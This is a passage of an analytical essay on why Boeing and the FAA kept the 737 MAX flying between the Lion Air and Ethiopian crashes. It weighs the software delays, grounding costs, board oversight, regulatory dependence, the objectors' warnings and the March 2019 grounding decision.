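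Boeing also made a submission to the FAA on 21 January, four days before the shutdown ended. Elwell's prepared testimony to the Senate described it as the proposed software change, which suggested that the FAA had held a repair for seven weeks before the second crash. Boeing called it a proposed certification plan, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Zero In on Boeing Safety Feature Linked to Twin Crashes*. Boeing's account fits the later dates better, because the company made its own test flight on 7 February and flew with the FAA on 12 March, and the agency was still waiting for a version ready for service in late March.

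Even if the shutdown delayed the software by a full five weeks, the delay probably did not determine whether the Ethiopian crash happened. Without it, Boeing's target date would have been 8 March instead of 12 April, leaving the FAA and the airlines two days before the crash to approve the software and install it worldwide. Boeing would also have had to meet the earlier target, and it missed the April one. The shutdown could have mattered more if it also interrupted discussions that would have settled the technical disagreements sooner, but there is no evidence that it did.

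### Nearly 150 more aircraft

Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, enlarging the fleet by about 60%, to 387 aircraft at 59 airlines, including 74 at US airlines. Assuming roughly steady deliveries, the new aircraft added about 30% to the fleet's total exposure over those months. If vanes failed at the same rate and pilots were as likely to respond correctly, the fleet's risk of a crash on any given day was about 60% higher by March than in October.

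Boeing expected this growth. Its risk worksheet of 15 November assumed a fleet of 560 aircraft before the correction. At that winter's delivery rate, the fleet would have reached that size about nine months after the Lion Air crash, and even at twice that rate, more than four months after. The figure is too large for a fleet that would have new software in early January, though Boeing may simply have chosen a cautious number.

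Besides grounding the whole fleet or letting it keep growing, Boeing could have held new aircraft at the factory until the software was ready, without disrupting airlines' existing schedules. The aircraft already flying would still have been at risk, but their number would not have grown, and Boeing would have had a reason to finish the software sooner. When the FAA lifted the grounding in 2020, it retained the authority to certify each MAX built since March 2019 and planned to review every one in person.

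### Faults found during the grounding

After the fleet stopped flying, engineers and inspectors found many more problems, several of them involving the systems that Boeing was repairing. In January 2020 the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, which had not happened in simulators. In April Boeing reported two more software faults. One could cause a runaway stabilizer unrelated to MCAS, and the other could disconnect the autopilot on final approach.

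The wiring also broke FAA rules. In about 12 places, bundles ran so close together that an electrical arc could damage them and, in an unlikely case, leave pilots unable to move the stabilizer with its electric motor. Boeing asked to leave the wires where they were, and the FAA refused.

Other faults came from manufacturing. Boeing found debris such as rags and tools in the fuel tanks and other interior spaces of about half the undelivered aircraft it inspected. Workers polishing engine housings had ground away some of the foil that shields engine wiring from radio energy. These defects raise doubts about Boeing's quality control but are little help in judging how long the MCAS repair should have taken.

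The computer and wiring faults are more relevant. Boeing's early dates wrongly assumed that MCAS needed only a limited change and that the rest of the trim system was sound. But the 20-month grounding is not a fair measure of how long the limited change needed, because the FAA examined far more after the second crash than it had planned to after the first. Without the second crash, the FAA might well have approved new software in mid-2019. Airlines would then have had a repair for the fault that brought down Lion Air 610, but would probably have kept flying with undiscovered wiring and flight computer problems.

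## What commercial pressure explains

Boeing delivered about 34 aircraft a month between the crashes, and a grounding would have stopped those deliveries, so the company had a financial reason to keep the fleet flying. Commercial pressure clearly shaped the aircraft's design, but its effect on the decisions made between the two crashes is harder to show, partly because the FAA agreed with Boeing despite having no financial stake in the deliveries.

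### The price of grounding the fleet in November 2018

Airlines pay for an aircraft in instalments, but the largest share, commonly around 60%, is due on delivery. If a 737 MAX sold for about $50 million, less than half its list price, the nearly 150 aircraft delivered between the crashes brought in about $7.5 billion, including about $4.5 billion on delivery. A grounding would have delayed most of this money rather than eliminated it. Boeing's permanent losses would have come from compensating airlines, storing aircraft and slowing production.

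Boeing's accounts give a rough idea of those losses. In July 2019, four months into the actual grounding, Boeing set aside $5.6 billion to compensate customers and raised its estimate of production costs by $1.7 billion. It assumed the aircraft would return to service about seven months after the grounding began. In November 2018, the fleet had about 240 aircraft instead of 387, and the FAA expected the repair in about eight months. Scaling the $7.3 billion total for both differences gives about $5 billion for a grounding that month, though $3 billion or $7 billion would be as easy to defend.

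The actual grounding cost far more. At a settlement hearing, Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for shareholders who sued Boeing's directors, said Boeing attributed more than $20 billion in economic harm to the grounding (Delaware Court of Chancery, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, hearing transcript, 2022). He argued that a grounding after the Lion Air crash would still have had "massive costs", but much smaller ones. Friedlander was defending a modest settlement, so he had no reason to exaggerate the savings from an early grounding.

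Boeing also risked losing orders, but a grounding of a few months would probably have lost it few. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that the MAX was already the best-selling jet in Boeing's history before the first crash. It competed directly with the Airbus A320neo, but Airbus had more than 5,000 unfilled orders for the neo, so an airline that switched would have waited years. Sales contracts also commonly let a customer cancel without penalty only after a delay of about a year. Customers did cancel more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but by then the grounding had lasted over a year and far fewer people were flying because of the pandemic.

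Deaths should have counted for more than money, but keeping the fleet flying was also a financial gamble. If a second crash would cost Boeing $20 billion and an early grounding $5 billion, waiting was cheaper only if the chance of a second crash was below about 25%. The table applies the $20 billion figure to the earlier illustration of how the risk depended on pilots.

| Share of crews that fail | Chance of a crash in 132 days | Expected cost to Boeing of waiting |
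|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | $0.2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 11% | $2.2 billion |
| 1 in 4 | 26% | $5.2 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 45% | $9 billion |

Boeing could not have known the $20 billion figure in advance, but it could easily have foreseen that a second crash would be very expensive. A company that cared only about profit would have kept the aircraft flying if it believed the FAA's assumption that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to the malfunction, and grounded it if it thought half would. So greed alone doesn't explain the decision to keep flying, which also depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond.

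Individual managers may have weighed the risks differently from the company. A grounding would have been a certain loss during their tenure, while a second crash was only a possibility. That could tempt a manager to accept a risk that was bad for Boeing, and to welcome an estimate that made the risk look small.

### The promise of no simulator training

Airbus launched the A320neo, an A320 with new, more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing had been considering a new design. In July 2011 American Airlines announced that it would buy 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. It wanted 100 of the Boeing aircraft to be 737s with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing launched that version, the 737 MAX, the following month.

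An updated 737 would reach airlines sooner than a new design, and pilots could move to it cheaply. Boeing aimed to keep the required training at Level B, which means computer or classroom instruction without a simulator. In its contract with Southwest, which flies only 737s, Boeing agreed to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. Southwest had ordered about 280, so Boeing stood to lose around $280 million. It would also have lost a selling point with every other airline that already flew the 737.

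At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system. Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot from 2015 to 2018, was responsible for dealing with the FAA on training. In March 2017 he wrote of a simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". A few months later, Lion Air asked about simulator training for its MAX pilots, and Boeing employees talked the airline out of it.

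Simulator training in 2017 might not have saved Lion Air 610, because an instructor who had never heard of MCAS could not have demonstrated its failure. But Boeing's promise that pilots would not need simulator training gave it a strong reason to keep MCAS out of manuals and courses. The promise does less to explain why MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane. The aircraft already had a second vane, and the engineers who discussed the danger in 2016 decided against a redesign because they thought pilots could cope.

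The US criminal case against Boeing concerned what the company told the FAA before the crashes, and did not address the decision to keep flying. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the company meets certain conditions. It agreed to a $243.6 million penalty and over $2 billion in compensation, according to the Delaware ruling *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). No trial tested the company's admission, and in 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecuted. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had breached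 the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. A judge rejected the guilty plea that Boeing then offered, and in May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. In return Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal reported. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit denied the victims' families' petitions. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime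 Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. In April the families asked the full court to review the ruling, according to *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026).

### Production and the share buyback

There is less evidence about the months between the crashes. Boeing had raised 737 production to 52 aircraft a month in mid-2018 and planned to reach 57 in 2019, a plan it kept after the Lion Air crash. On 30 January 2019, the day it proposed training pilots on the repaired MCAS through reading alone, it announced that its annual revenue had passed $100 billion for the first time and forecast about 900 airliner deliveries for 2019. Boeing cut 737 production to 42 a month only after the second crash, and stopped it in January 2020.

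On 17 December 2018 Boeing's board authorised the company to buy back up to $20 billion of its own shares and raised the dividend by 20%. On the same day, Boeing staff gave the FAA an overview of how the company had developed MCAS. The board's decision looks more like an annual routine than a response to the crash, because a year earlier Boeing had announced an $18 billion buyback authorisation and raised the dividend by the same percentage.

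The buybacks show that Boeing's directors did not take the prospect of a long grounding seriously, since a board that did would have wanted to keep cash in reserve. Boeing spent $2.3 billion on its own shares in early 2019 before suspending purchases in March. In 2018 it had spent $9 billion, well above the rough cost of an early grounding. Boeing could have afforded to ground the aircraft, so financial desperation is not a plausible explanation for keeping it in service.

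The clearest sign of commercial pressure in these months is that Muilenburg suggested dropping the software redesign from the November press release after the share price had fallen. That is evidence of pressure on what Boeing told investors and passengers. None of the main inquiries published a document in which anyone at Boeing weighed a grounding against its cost. Boeing's managers may have avoided writing that down, or they may never have considered a grounding seriously enough to estimate its cost.

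### What the board discussed

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed part of the case to proceed. Her ruling is harsh, but she was deciding only whether the claims were strong enough to go further. At that stage a judge accepts well-supported allegations as true, and the directors had not yet testified.

Zurn wrote that the board had "passively accepted Muilenburg's assurances" and had not pressed for more information. She described management's reports to it as "one-sided at best and false at worst". The directors' lawyers, Abrams and Shindel (2021), in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification*, asked her to make clear that these were not findings of fact. Both sides' accounts give much the same sequence of events:

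- **5 November 2018:** Muilenburg sent the directors a message about how the official investigations would work. It was the earliest briefing in the court record, a week after the crash.
- **23 November:** The board held a special call about the crash, the day after Thanksgiving. Zurn noted that attendance was optional. The directors' lawyers stressed that the call dealt with nothing else.
- **16–17 December:** The board held its regular meeting and approved the buyback and dividend.
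- **February 2019:** The board decided to put off any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs, unless it later saw a need for one.
- **12–13 March:** The directors learned in the evening that MCAS might have played a part in the Ethiopian crash. They met the next morning and recommended grounding the fleet.

Zurn faulted the message of 5 November for leaving out MCAS, the dependence on one sensor and the missing alert. Abrams and Shindel replied that these details were still emerging or unknown. That is fair regarding the cause of the crash, but Boeing sent its bulletin on false angle-of-attack data the next day and had known about the faulty alert since August 2017. Muilenburg himself may not have known, which would mean important information was not reaching the chief executive either.

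David Calhoun, then the lead director and later the chief executive, said in 2019 interviews that the board had considered whether to recommend grounding after the Lion Air crash. The shareholders called this false because no minutes recorded such a discussion. His lawyers argued that the lack of minutes proved little, and that Muilenburg had told the board that Boeing's engineers and the FAA considered the aircraft safe to fly. Directors may well have asked about a grounding on a call and accepted that answer. They are less likely to have examined the question closely, since a serious debate about grounding the company's most important product would normally leave some trace.

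A private email from Arthur Collins, another director, supports the view that the board was sincere. In March 2019 he proposed spending a two-day meeting on quality at Boeing, which the shareholders read as an admission that the board had neglected safety. But he also wrote that he did not believe there was a systemic quality problem, and he had little reason to pretend in a message to a colleague.

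The case settled for $237.5 million before trial, so no court decided what the directors had known. Friedlander told the Delaware Court of Chancery that the money would come from the directors' liability insurance, which had a limit of $550 million. He considered the claim about the months after the Lion Air crash stronger than the one about the aircraft's original design, because by then the directors had a specific reason to ask about safety.

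### Competition

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing updated the 737, promised airlines that their pilots would need no simulator training and was reluctant to discuss MCAS. It also helps explain the press release that followed the Lion Air crash, the proposal for the least demanding level of training and the decision to keep delivering aircraft.

Commercial pressure does not explain why Boeing's Safety Review Board called repeated MCAS activation a safety issue within weeks of the Lion Air crash, or why engineers began a redesign immediately. A company concerned only with protecting sales would have had reason to avoid both.

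Commercial pressure doesn't explain the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying either. The agency earns nothing from aircraft sales, and Congress removed the promotion of aviation from its mission in 1996. The explanation fits Europe's regulator even less well. Airbus is based in the European Union and would have gained from doubts about the MAX, yet European officials also let the aircraft fly until the second crash. Regulators can feel commercial pressure indirectly, since grounding a popular aircraft disrupts airlines and angers politicians. But rivalry between Boeing and Airbus can't have led both regulators to the same conclusion.

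### Company culture

Critics of Boeing often say that engineers stopped running the company after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and that its managers began to put costs and schedules ahead of safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure begins its history of the MAX with that merger and lists production pressure among the causes of the failure.

Culture explains well why Boeing failed to pass on information. Its chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one vane, and managers never sent airlines the drafted notice about the faulty alert. In the shareholder settlement, Boeing agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise and separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive. These terms suggest that the company's leadership had lacked such safeguards. Zurn wrote in 2026 that, under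 the new system, the board or its safety committee should learn of a significant incident within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

Culture is a weaker explanation for the decision to keep flying, because the people who made it had the most important information. The engineers and the safety board had identified the danger by mid-November and still judged that the fleet could fly. A healthier culture would have helped only if it had led someone to challenge that judgement.

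Better reporting may not be enough for that. After the reforms, Boeing's board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight because of poor manufacturing. In August 2026 Zurn dismissed a second shareholder suit over that accident, finding that the board had been attentive to safety and had received no warning that required it to act. The comparison with 2018 is imperfect because directors in 2024 would have had to find an unknown mistake in a factory, while the directors in November 2018 needed only to ask how anyone knew that pilots could handle a hazard Boeing had already identified.

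Cultural explanations of accidents are also hard to test. Investigators reading emails after a disaster would find cynical jokes and complaints about deadlines at almost any company. Testing the explanation would require knowing how often companies with similar emails have no accident, and the MAX inquiries were not designed to find that out.

### The FAA's dependence on Boeing

The FAA's dependence on Boeing best explains its slow start. FAA staff learned basic facts about MCAS only after the Lion Air crash, and they apparently never had the 2012 simulator result. European officials relied on the FAA in much the same way, which also explains Europe's decision. The authorities' shared conclusion was closer to one judgement that the others had adopted than to several independent ones.

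The House staff went further and called the relationship regulatory capture, meaning that an agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. In 2021 Zurn likewise wrote that Boeing had "significant sway over the FAA", though Abrams and Shindel objected that she was repeating the shareholders' allegations. The FAA's conduct that winter only partly fits capture, because an agency that simply served Boeing would have had little reason to act as it did. The FAA wanted the redesign sooner than Boeing did, and it doubted that reading was enough training for the new software. Its engineers made their own forecast of 15 crashes.

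A lack of information does not fully explain the FAA's decision either, because the agency could have questioned its own figure of one failing crew in 100 without knowing anything Boeing had kept secret.

### Honest misjudgement

Perhaps the people involved believed that pilots would cope. This explains more of the decision to keep flying than the other accounts do, because it applies to Boeing, the FAA and foreign regulators. It explains why Boeing took a risk that was likely to lose money if crews were unreliable, and it fits Bahrami's answers to committee staff and Collins's email. They had some reason to believe this, since the crew that flew the Lion Air plane the night before it crashed had survived by using an existing checklist.

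But honest errors should go in both directions, and these mostly favoured keeping the plane flying. Boeing and the FAA took the surviving crew as a sign of what pilots could do and gave less weight to the crew that died. The FAA also relied on the December estimate, which supported flying, but not on the March draft, which pointed against it. Misjudgement also can't explain the press release, because Boeing removed a fact it knew was true.

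Commercial pressure can produce this pattern without anyone lying. A manager who wants an aircraft to be safe, but whose results for the year depend on delivering it, will accept a reassuring assumption after one meeting and ask for more data about an alarming one. The FAA had a weaker reason to do the same, because it had certified the aircraft and had said publicly that a directive was enough for now. The most plausible account is that the belief about pilots was sincere, and that almost nobody with the power to ground the aircraft had a strong reason to test it. A few days in a simulator with ordinary airline crews would have cost almost nothing compared with a $5 billion grounding, but a bad result could have made that grounding hard to avoid.

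## Who objected and what finally grounded the fleet

A pilots' union, an airline and a retired factory manager, none of whom could ground the fleet, questioned whether it should keep flying. All three took concerns to Boeing between late November and February. They had not seen Boeing's 2012 simulator result or the FAA's forecast of 15 crashes, which became public only in late 2019.

### The American Airlines pilots

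The pilots' union at American Airlines, which had 24 MAXs in service when the Lion Air plane crashed, came closest to asking for a grounding. Its leaders met in Fort Worth on 27 November 2018 with Boeing vice president Mike Sinnett, senior test pilot Craig Bomben and a Boeing lobbyist. The union recorded the meeting and later released the audio, according to TIME's *American Airlines Pilots Confronted Boeing About Safety Issues Before Ethiopia Crash*.

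By then the pilots had learned what MCAS did from Boeing's message to airlines, and they were angry that nobody had told them earlier. Michael Michaelis, the union's head of safety, wanted Boeing to press the FAA for a second emergency directive, this time requiring a software update. Gelles and Kitroeff, who reviewed the recording for the New York Times, wrote that such an order would probably have taken the MAX out of service for a while. The new software did not exist yet, so airlines could have kept flying the plane only if the FAA had set a distant deadline.

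Sinnett refused. He said nobody had concluded that MCAS was the "sole cause" of the Lion Air crash, and that pilots had the training to handle a malfunction, especially now that they knew about the system. He also said Boeing did not want to "rush and do a crappy job of fixing the right things" or to fix the wrong things.

The warning about haste is good advice for writing flight-control software, but it does not answer Michaelis's objection. Slow, careful work on the software is dangerous only if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, so it is as much an argument for a grounding as against one. Sinnett's "sole cause" test was also far too strict, because few accidents have a single cause. KNKT eventually listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash.

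Sinnett also admitted that Boeing was asking itself whether the design assumptions on which the aircraft's safety depended had been "really even valid". Within the hour, as the meeting ended, the union's spokesman, Dennis Tajer, asked him whether he was comfortable that the situation was under control before any software fix. Sinnett replied, "Absolutely."

The union did not get the directive it wanted. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its president, Daniel Carey, thanked the Boeing officials for being "candid and forthright". The officials had left out important details, and the committee's staff could not tell whether the officials knew them. Published accounts of the meeting do not describe the union taking its request to the FAA, which could have issued the directive without Boeing's support.

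Carey (2019) told Congress that Boeing's new software included many of the changes the pilots had demanded in November. He also described an April 2019 meeting where an FAA official said that nobody since 1967 had validated a critical checklist for recovering from an MCAS failure. The official worried about how hard pilots might have to work to trim the aircraft by hand, which the Ethiopian crew had been unable to do.

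### Ethiopian Airlines' questions

On 1 December, four days after the union meeting, Ethiopian Airlines' chief pilot emailed Boeing with detailed questions about what crews should do if they faced a series of warnings on the MAX. The second question was what to deal with first if MCAS was involved in several emergencies at once. Years later, a New York Times article revealed Boeing's internal discussion of the email. The Oman Observer republished it as *Email From Boeing to Ethiopian Airlines sheds light on a tragic crash*.

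Jim Webb, Boeing's chief pilot, proposed not answering the first two questions because they concerned an accident still under investigation. Most of his colleagues agreed. Simon Lie, an investigator on Boeing's Lion Air team, thought the company could answer the second without breaking the rules, but said he would defer to the others. The next day Webb told the airline that both questions "directly relate to the accident scenario" and that he could discuss only the current system and the November bulletin.

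Boeing's justification was Annex 13, the international rules for accident investigations. Without such rules, a manufacturer could spread its own version of events before investigators finish, so companies that help an investigation have good reason to be careful about what they disclose. But former NTSB chairman Jim Hall said he knew of no case in which anyone had used the provision to withhold critical safety information, according to AVweb's *Damning New Evidence In Boeing's 737 MAX Response*. Boeing said that the NTSB had supported its decision and that in November Boeing had sent every MAX operator, including Ethiopian, information about an MCAS malfunction.

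An engineer could have answered the second question from the design of the aircraft, without revealing anything about the Lion Air investigation. Boeing applied the rule much more strictly to the airline than to itself. It had just spent an hour discussing MCAS and the accident with American's pilots, and in its press release that day it had highlighted facts from the Indonesian preliminary report that suited the company.

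Ethiopian investigators later called the airline's questions "safety critical" and suggested that answers might have prevented the crash. That is possible, since the crew of flight 302 faced just such a combination of warnings. But Boeing may not have had a good answer, because it had never tested how pilots coped with all the alarms a faulty vane could set off. Even a reply that it did not know would have told the airline more about the danger than the bulletin had.

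The airline also had a warning from one of its own pilots, von Hoesslin, who had quizzed copilots about the bulletin. On 13 December he urged his superiors to improve training on MCAS. The Los Angeles Times' *Ethiopian Airlines pilot warned more 737 Max training was needed months before* (2019) reports that he wrote "it will be a crash for sure" if pilots struggling with a malfunction also got, for example, a warning that they were too close to the ground. Ethiopian could have stopped flying its MAXs until Boeing answered, or given crews more practice. It had more reason for concern than most airlines, but it was relying on a manufacturer and a regulator that both considered the bulletin sufficient.

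### Edward Pierson's letters

In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the plant in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing builds the 737, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and schedule pressure might be putting hidden defects into aircraft. He recommended stopping the production line. When they met in July, Pierson, who had served 30 years in the US Navy, said the military would have stopped in such conditions. The programme head replied that the military "isn't a profit-making organization", according to Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*. Pierson retired early that August.

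After the Lion Air crash, Pierson spent weeks trying to reach the Boeing employees who were helping the investigators. On 19 December he wrote to Muilenburg. Boeing's lawyers spoke to him several times in January, and he asked them for an independent team to examine production records and interview workers. On 14 February a company lawyer answered that Boeing had seen nothing in its data to suggest hidden quality or safety problems. Five days later Pierson wrote to every member of the board and asked them to pass his concerns to the FAA, the NTSB and the Indonesian authorities. No director replied before or after the Ethiopian crash.

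Pierson never identified a specific production fault that caused either crash. He told Boeing's lawyers that "production mistakes may have been made", and told Congress that conditions at the factory may have contributed to the crashes. The House committee, which was sympathetic to him, found no evidence that the problems he described had done so. Pierson knew nothing about the design of MCAS when he raised those problems.

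The evidence on the vanes gives Pierson's theory only limited support. The vane that fed MCAS false readings on the last two Lion Air flights was a replacement that an outside repair shop had miscalibrated. But the airline had replaced the original because it was faulty, as Boeing confirmed in a December 2018 test, and the aircraft was only a few months old. On the Ethiopian aircraft, local investigators suspected an electrical fault, which would fit his theory, but US investigators thought a bird strike was more likely. More than three years later, Pierson (2022) was still asking the NTSB to look into electrical faults from the factory.

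Pierson also counted 13 other safety incidents on nearly new MAXs. With the two crashes, that came to about 4% of the aircraft delivered. He acknowledged that he could not produce the same count for other new airliners, and without it nobody can tell whether 4% is high.

Pierson did not ask Boeing to ground the MAX, but his letter gave the board a reason to ask management whether the aircraft was safe. A director who asked could have learned that Boeing's own Safety Review Board had found a safety problem in November, in the software rather than the factory. Pierson also had trouble getting regulators to listen. In August 2019 the NTSB told him that his concerns fell outside its role in the investigations, and the FAA interviewed him only in early 2020, after members of Congress pressed it to do so.

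### Why other regulators followed the FAA

Before 10 March, nobody with the authority to ground the MAX appears to have formally asked for a grounding. Boeing's directors may have discussed one, but no minutes record it. No foreign regulator closed its airspace to the aircraft during that time.

Brazil's regulator, ANAC, had looked at MCAS more closely than most. It evaluates every new foreign model before airlines can fly it in Brazil. Its evaluation of the MAX, published in January 2018, nine months before the Lion Air crash, identified MCAS as a difference from earlier 737s that required pilot training. Airlines had to show that their pilots had received this training before they could start flying the MAX. Boeing had persuaded the FAA, by contrast, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But ANAC did not necessarily know how MCAS could fail, and Brazil too let the MAX fly after the first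 crash.

There is no sign that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked for anything beyond the FAA's directive during the winter. It became much more demanding after the second crash. According to Pierson's testimony, the agency told the European Parliament in September 2019 that Boeing had not yet given an appropriate response to its concerns about the angle-of-attack system.

Regulators have practical reasons to follow the authority that certified an aircraft. That authority has the design documents and test results, and it can question the manufacturer's engineers directly. If every country repeated that work, new aircraft would take far longer to enter service, and small countries could not afford the specialists. The arrangement is also reciprocal, since the FAA accepts much of Europe's work on Airbus aircraft and Europe accepts much of the FAA's work on Boeing's.

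When the FAA approved the repaired MAX in November 2020, Brazil's regulator, ANAC, based its own decision on the FAA's directive, but only after completing a separate validation. ANAC had already worked with the FAA and the European and Canadian regulators on the changes.

A foreign regulator that grounded the MAX on its own in November 2018 would in effect have been contradicting the FAA about an American aircraft. It would have done so knowing less about the aircraft than the FAA did, and without the FAA's risk estimate.

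### The four days in March

Flight 302 crashed on Sunday 10 March. Like Lion Air 610, it was a nearly new MAX that went down within minutes of takeoff, but nobody yet had its flight recorders.

On Monday the FAA received preliminary flight data, but it was too raw to compare with the detailed recording from the Lion Air flight, according to the inspector general's 2023 review, which AVweb quoted. Officials were also getting information about the aircraft's configuration that suggested MCAS might not have been involved. The quoted passage doesn't specify this information, but it may have concerned the flaps. Flight 302 had crashed so soon after takeoff that its flaps might still have been extended, which would have kept MCAS inactive.

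That day the FAA sent foreign regulators a notice that allowed the MAX to keep flying. The agency acknowledged that others were comparing the two crashes but wrote that "we have not been provided data to draw any conclusions or take any actions".

By Tuesday 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. Airlines in Brazil, India, Norway, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and elsewhere had grounded their own MAXs. At 6.10 that evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, announced that the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

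Elwell added that no other aviation authority had given the FAA data that would justify action. That was a weak reason to wait, because those authorities normally depended on the FAA for information about the MAX. Most of them had grounded it without better data than he had. A good overall record was also weak evidence about a rare fault, since nearly every flight would go normally even if the fault was very dangerous.

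Individual engineers at the FAA's Seattle office disagreed with him and recommended grounding the MAX because the two accidents looked similar to them, according to The Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). On 12 March, one engineer drafted the calculation that put the risk at more than 13 times the guideline. News outlets later disagreed about whether managers had overruled these engineers or simply waited for data, but both descriptions can be true. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, quoted the inspector general's finding that officials in both Washington and Seattle chose to wait, so headquarters did not simply overrule the local experts.

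On the morning of Wednesday 13 March, Beth Pasztor, a Boeing vice president for safety, told Bahrami on an urgent call that the company had new information. Boeing overlaid the paths of the two flights on a screen and explained how alike they were. It also reported that investigators had found a flap actuator, a part that moves the flaps, in the retracted position. Bahrami told House staff that he recalled no conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes, although emails show that he and Pasztor had scheduled a call about Lion Air for 25 January.

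The actuator showed that MCAS could have been active, which removed a strong reason to think the crashes were unrelated. Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported that investigators had also recovered the jackscrew, which moves the horizontal stabilizer, and that it showed the stabilizer in an unusual position. MCAS was one possible explanation.

Bahrami said he told Boeing the FAA would get back to them, then walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". Boeing's directors also recommended a grounding that morning. The FAA, the last major regulator to act, issued its order at 3 p.m., citing evidence from the crash site and "newly refined satellite data".

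By then the FAA was under heavy pressure, which may have affected how quickly it moved on Wednesday. But its emails from those days, which the inspector general reviewed, support its claim that it had been waiting for better data. Bahrami's account also fits that claim, since he asked for a grounding as soon as he saw the comparison.

### Who had to prove what

The FAA had much the same facts as the regulators that grounded the MAX first, but it would not ground the aircraft without evidence that the two crashes were connected. The other regulators wanted evidence that the MAX was safe before they would let it fly.

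There is a good case for the FAA's approach. Early reports after a crash are often wrong, and a regulator that grounds aircraft because two crashes look alike will sometimes ground a safe model. If the cause turns out to be a bomb or an engine failure, the grounding will have disrupted travel needlessly and may have sent engineers after the wrong problem. In March 2019 the FAA also had specific information suggesting a cause other than MCAS.

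A grounding is also hard to reverse. The FAA could in principle have stopped flights for three days and allowed them again if the crashes proved unrelated, but once a regulator has grounded an aircraft, the public expects proof that it is safe, and investigators may find other faults while they look. The "temporary" grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months. An official who expects a long grounding will want more evidence before ordering one.

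Still, the FAA set its standard for grounding the MAX too high in this case. A manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it enters service, and regulators then generally assume that it is safe until something shows otherwise. The FAA had already declared an unsafe condition in the MAX in its directive of 7 November. It let the fleet keep flying because it believed its instructions to pilots would control the danger until Boeing repaired the software. When another MAX crashed soon after takeoff, the FAA needed to ask whether those instructions had failed. Instead, it treated the MAX much like an aircraft whose safety nobody had seriously questioned.

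The engineer's draft calculation gives a rough idea of how sure the FAA needed to be. The engineer appears to have assumed that MCAS caused both crashes, and the result was more than 13 times the guideline. If so, even a one-in-13 chance that the crashes shared a cause was enough to reach the guideline, and the FAA would have had to be about 92% sure that they were unrelated to keep the fleet flying by its own standard. The agency was far less sure than that, having told other regulators the day before that it could not draw any conclusions.

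The three-day delay itself probably added little risk. The FAA official's estimate of a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days works out to a little over 1% in three days. Besides foreign flights in US territory, the FAA directly controlled only the 74 aircraft at US airlines, about a fifth of the fleet, so the chance that its delay would lead to a third crash was roughly 0.3%. A regulator could reasonably accept that risk while it waited for data due within days. The wait after the Lion Air crash lasted more than four months and exposed the whole fleet, and the FAA was not waiting for any particular evidence that would have led it to ground the aircraft.

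### What the second crash added

The FAA learned little from the Ethiopian crash about how MCAS could bring down an aircraft. The agency had already described this in November, and by December it had a complete flight recording from Lion Air 610. When it grounded the fleet, it had no recorder data from flight 302 and was relying on satellite tracks and parts from the wreckage. That was much less evidence than it had about the first accident when it decided to let the MAX keep flying.

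The second crash weakened the explanations that had made the first look like a special case. It involved a different airline, country, maintenance crew and pilots, and Flight 302 had no miscalibrated vane from the repair shop that had supplied Lion Air. Less than four weeks before the second crash, Bahrami and his colleagues had described Lion Air to members of Congress as a "one-off". That description no longer fit after two similar crashes in a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft.

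Ethiopian's crews had received the interim instructions, yet one of them had apparently lost control in the same way as the Lion Air crew. The FAA did not yet know that the Ethiopian pilots had used the cutout switches, which the preliminary report revealed in April. But the same fault had probably caused another fatal crash four months after the directive, and that was strong evidence against the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

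Finally, the Ethiopian Airlines crash made other regulators willing to ground the MAX before the FAA did. A country that grounded it in November would have been alone in contradicting the FAA, but by the evening of 12 March so many had done so that the FAA had to explain why it hadn't.

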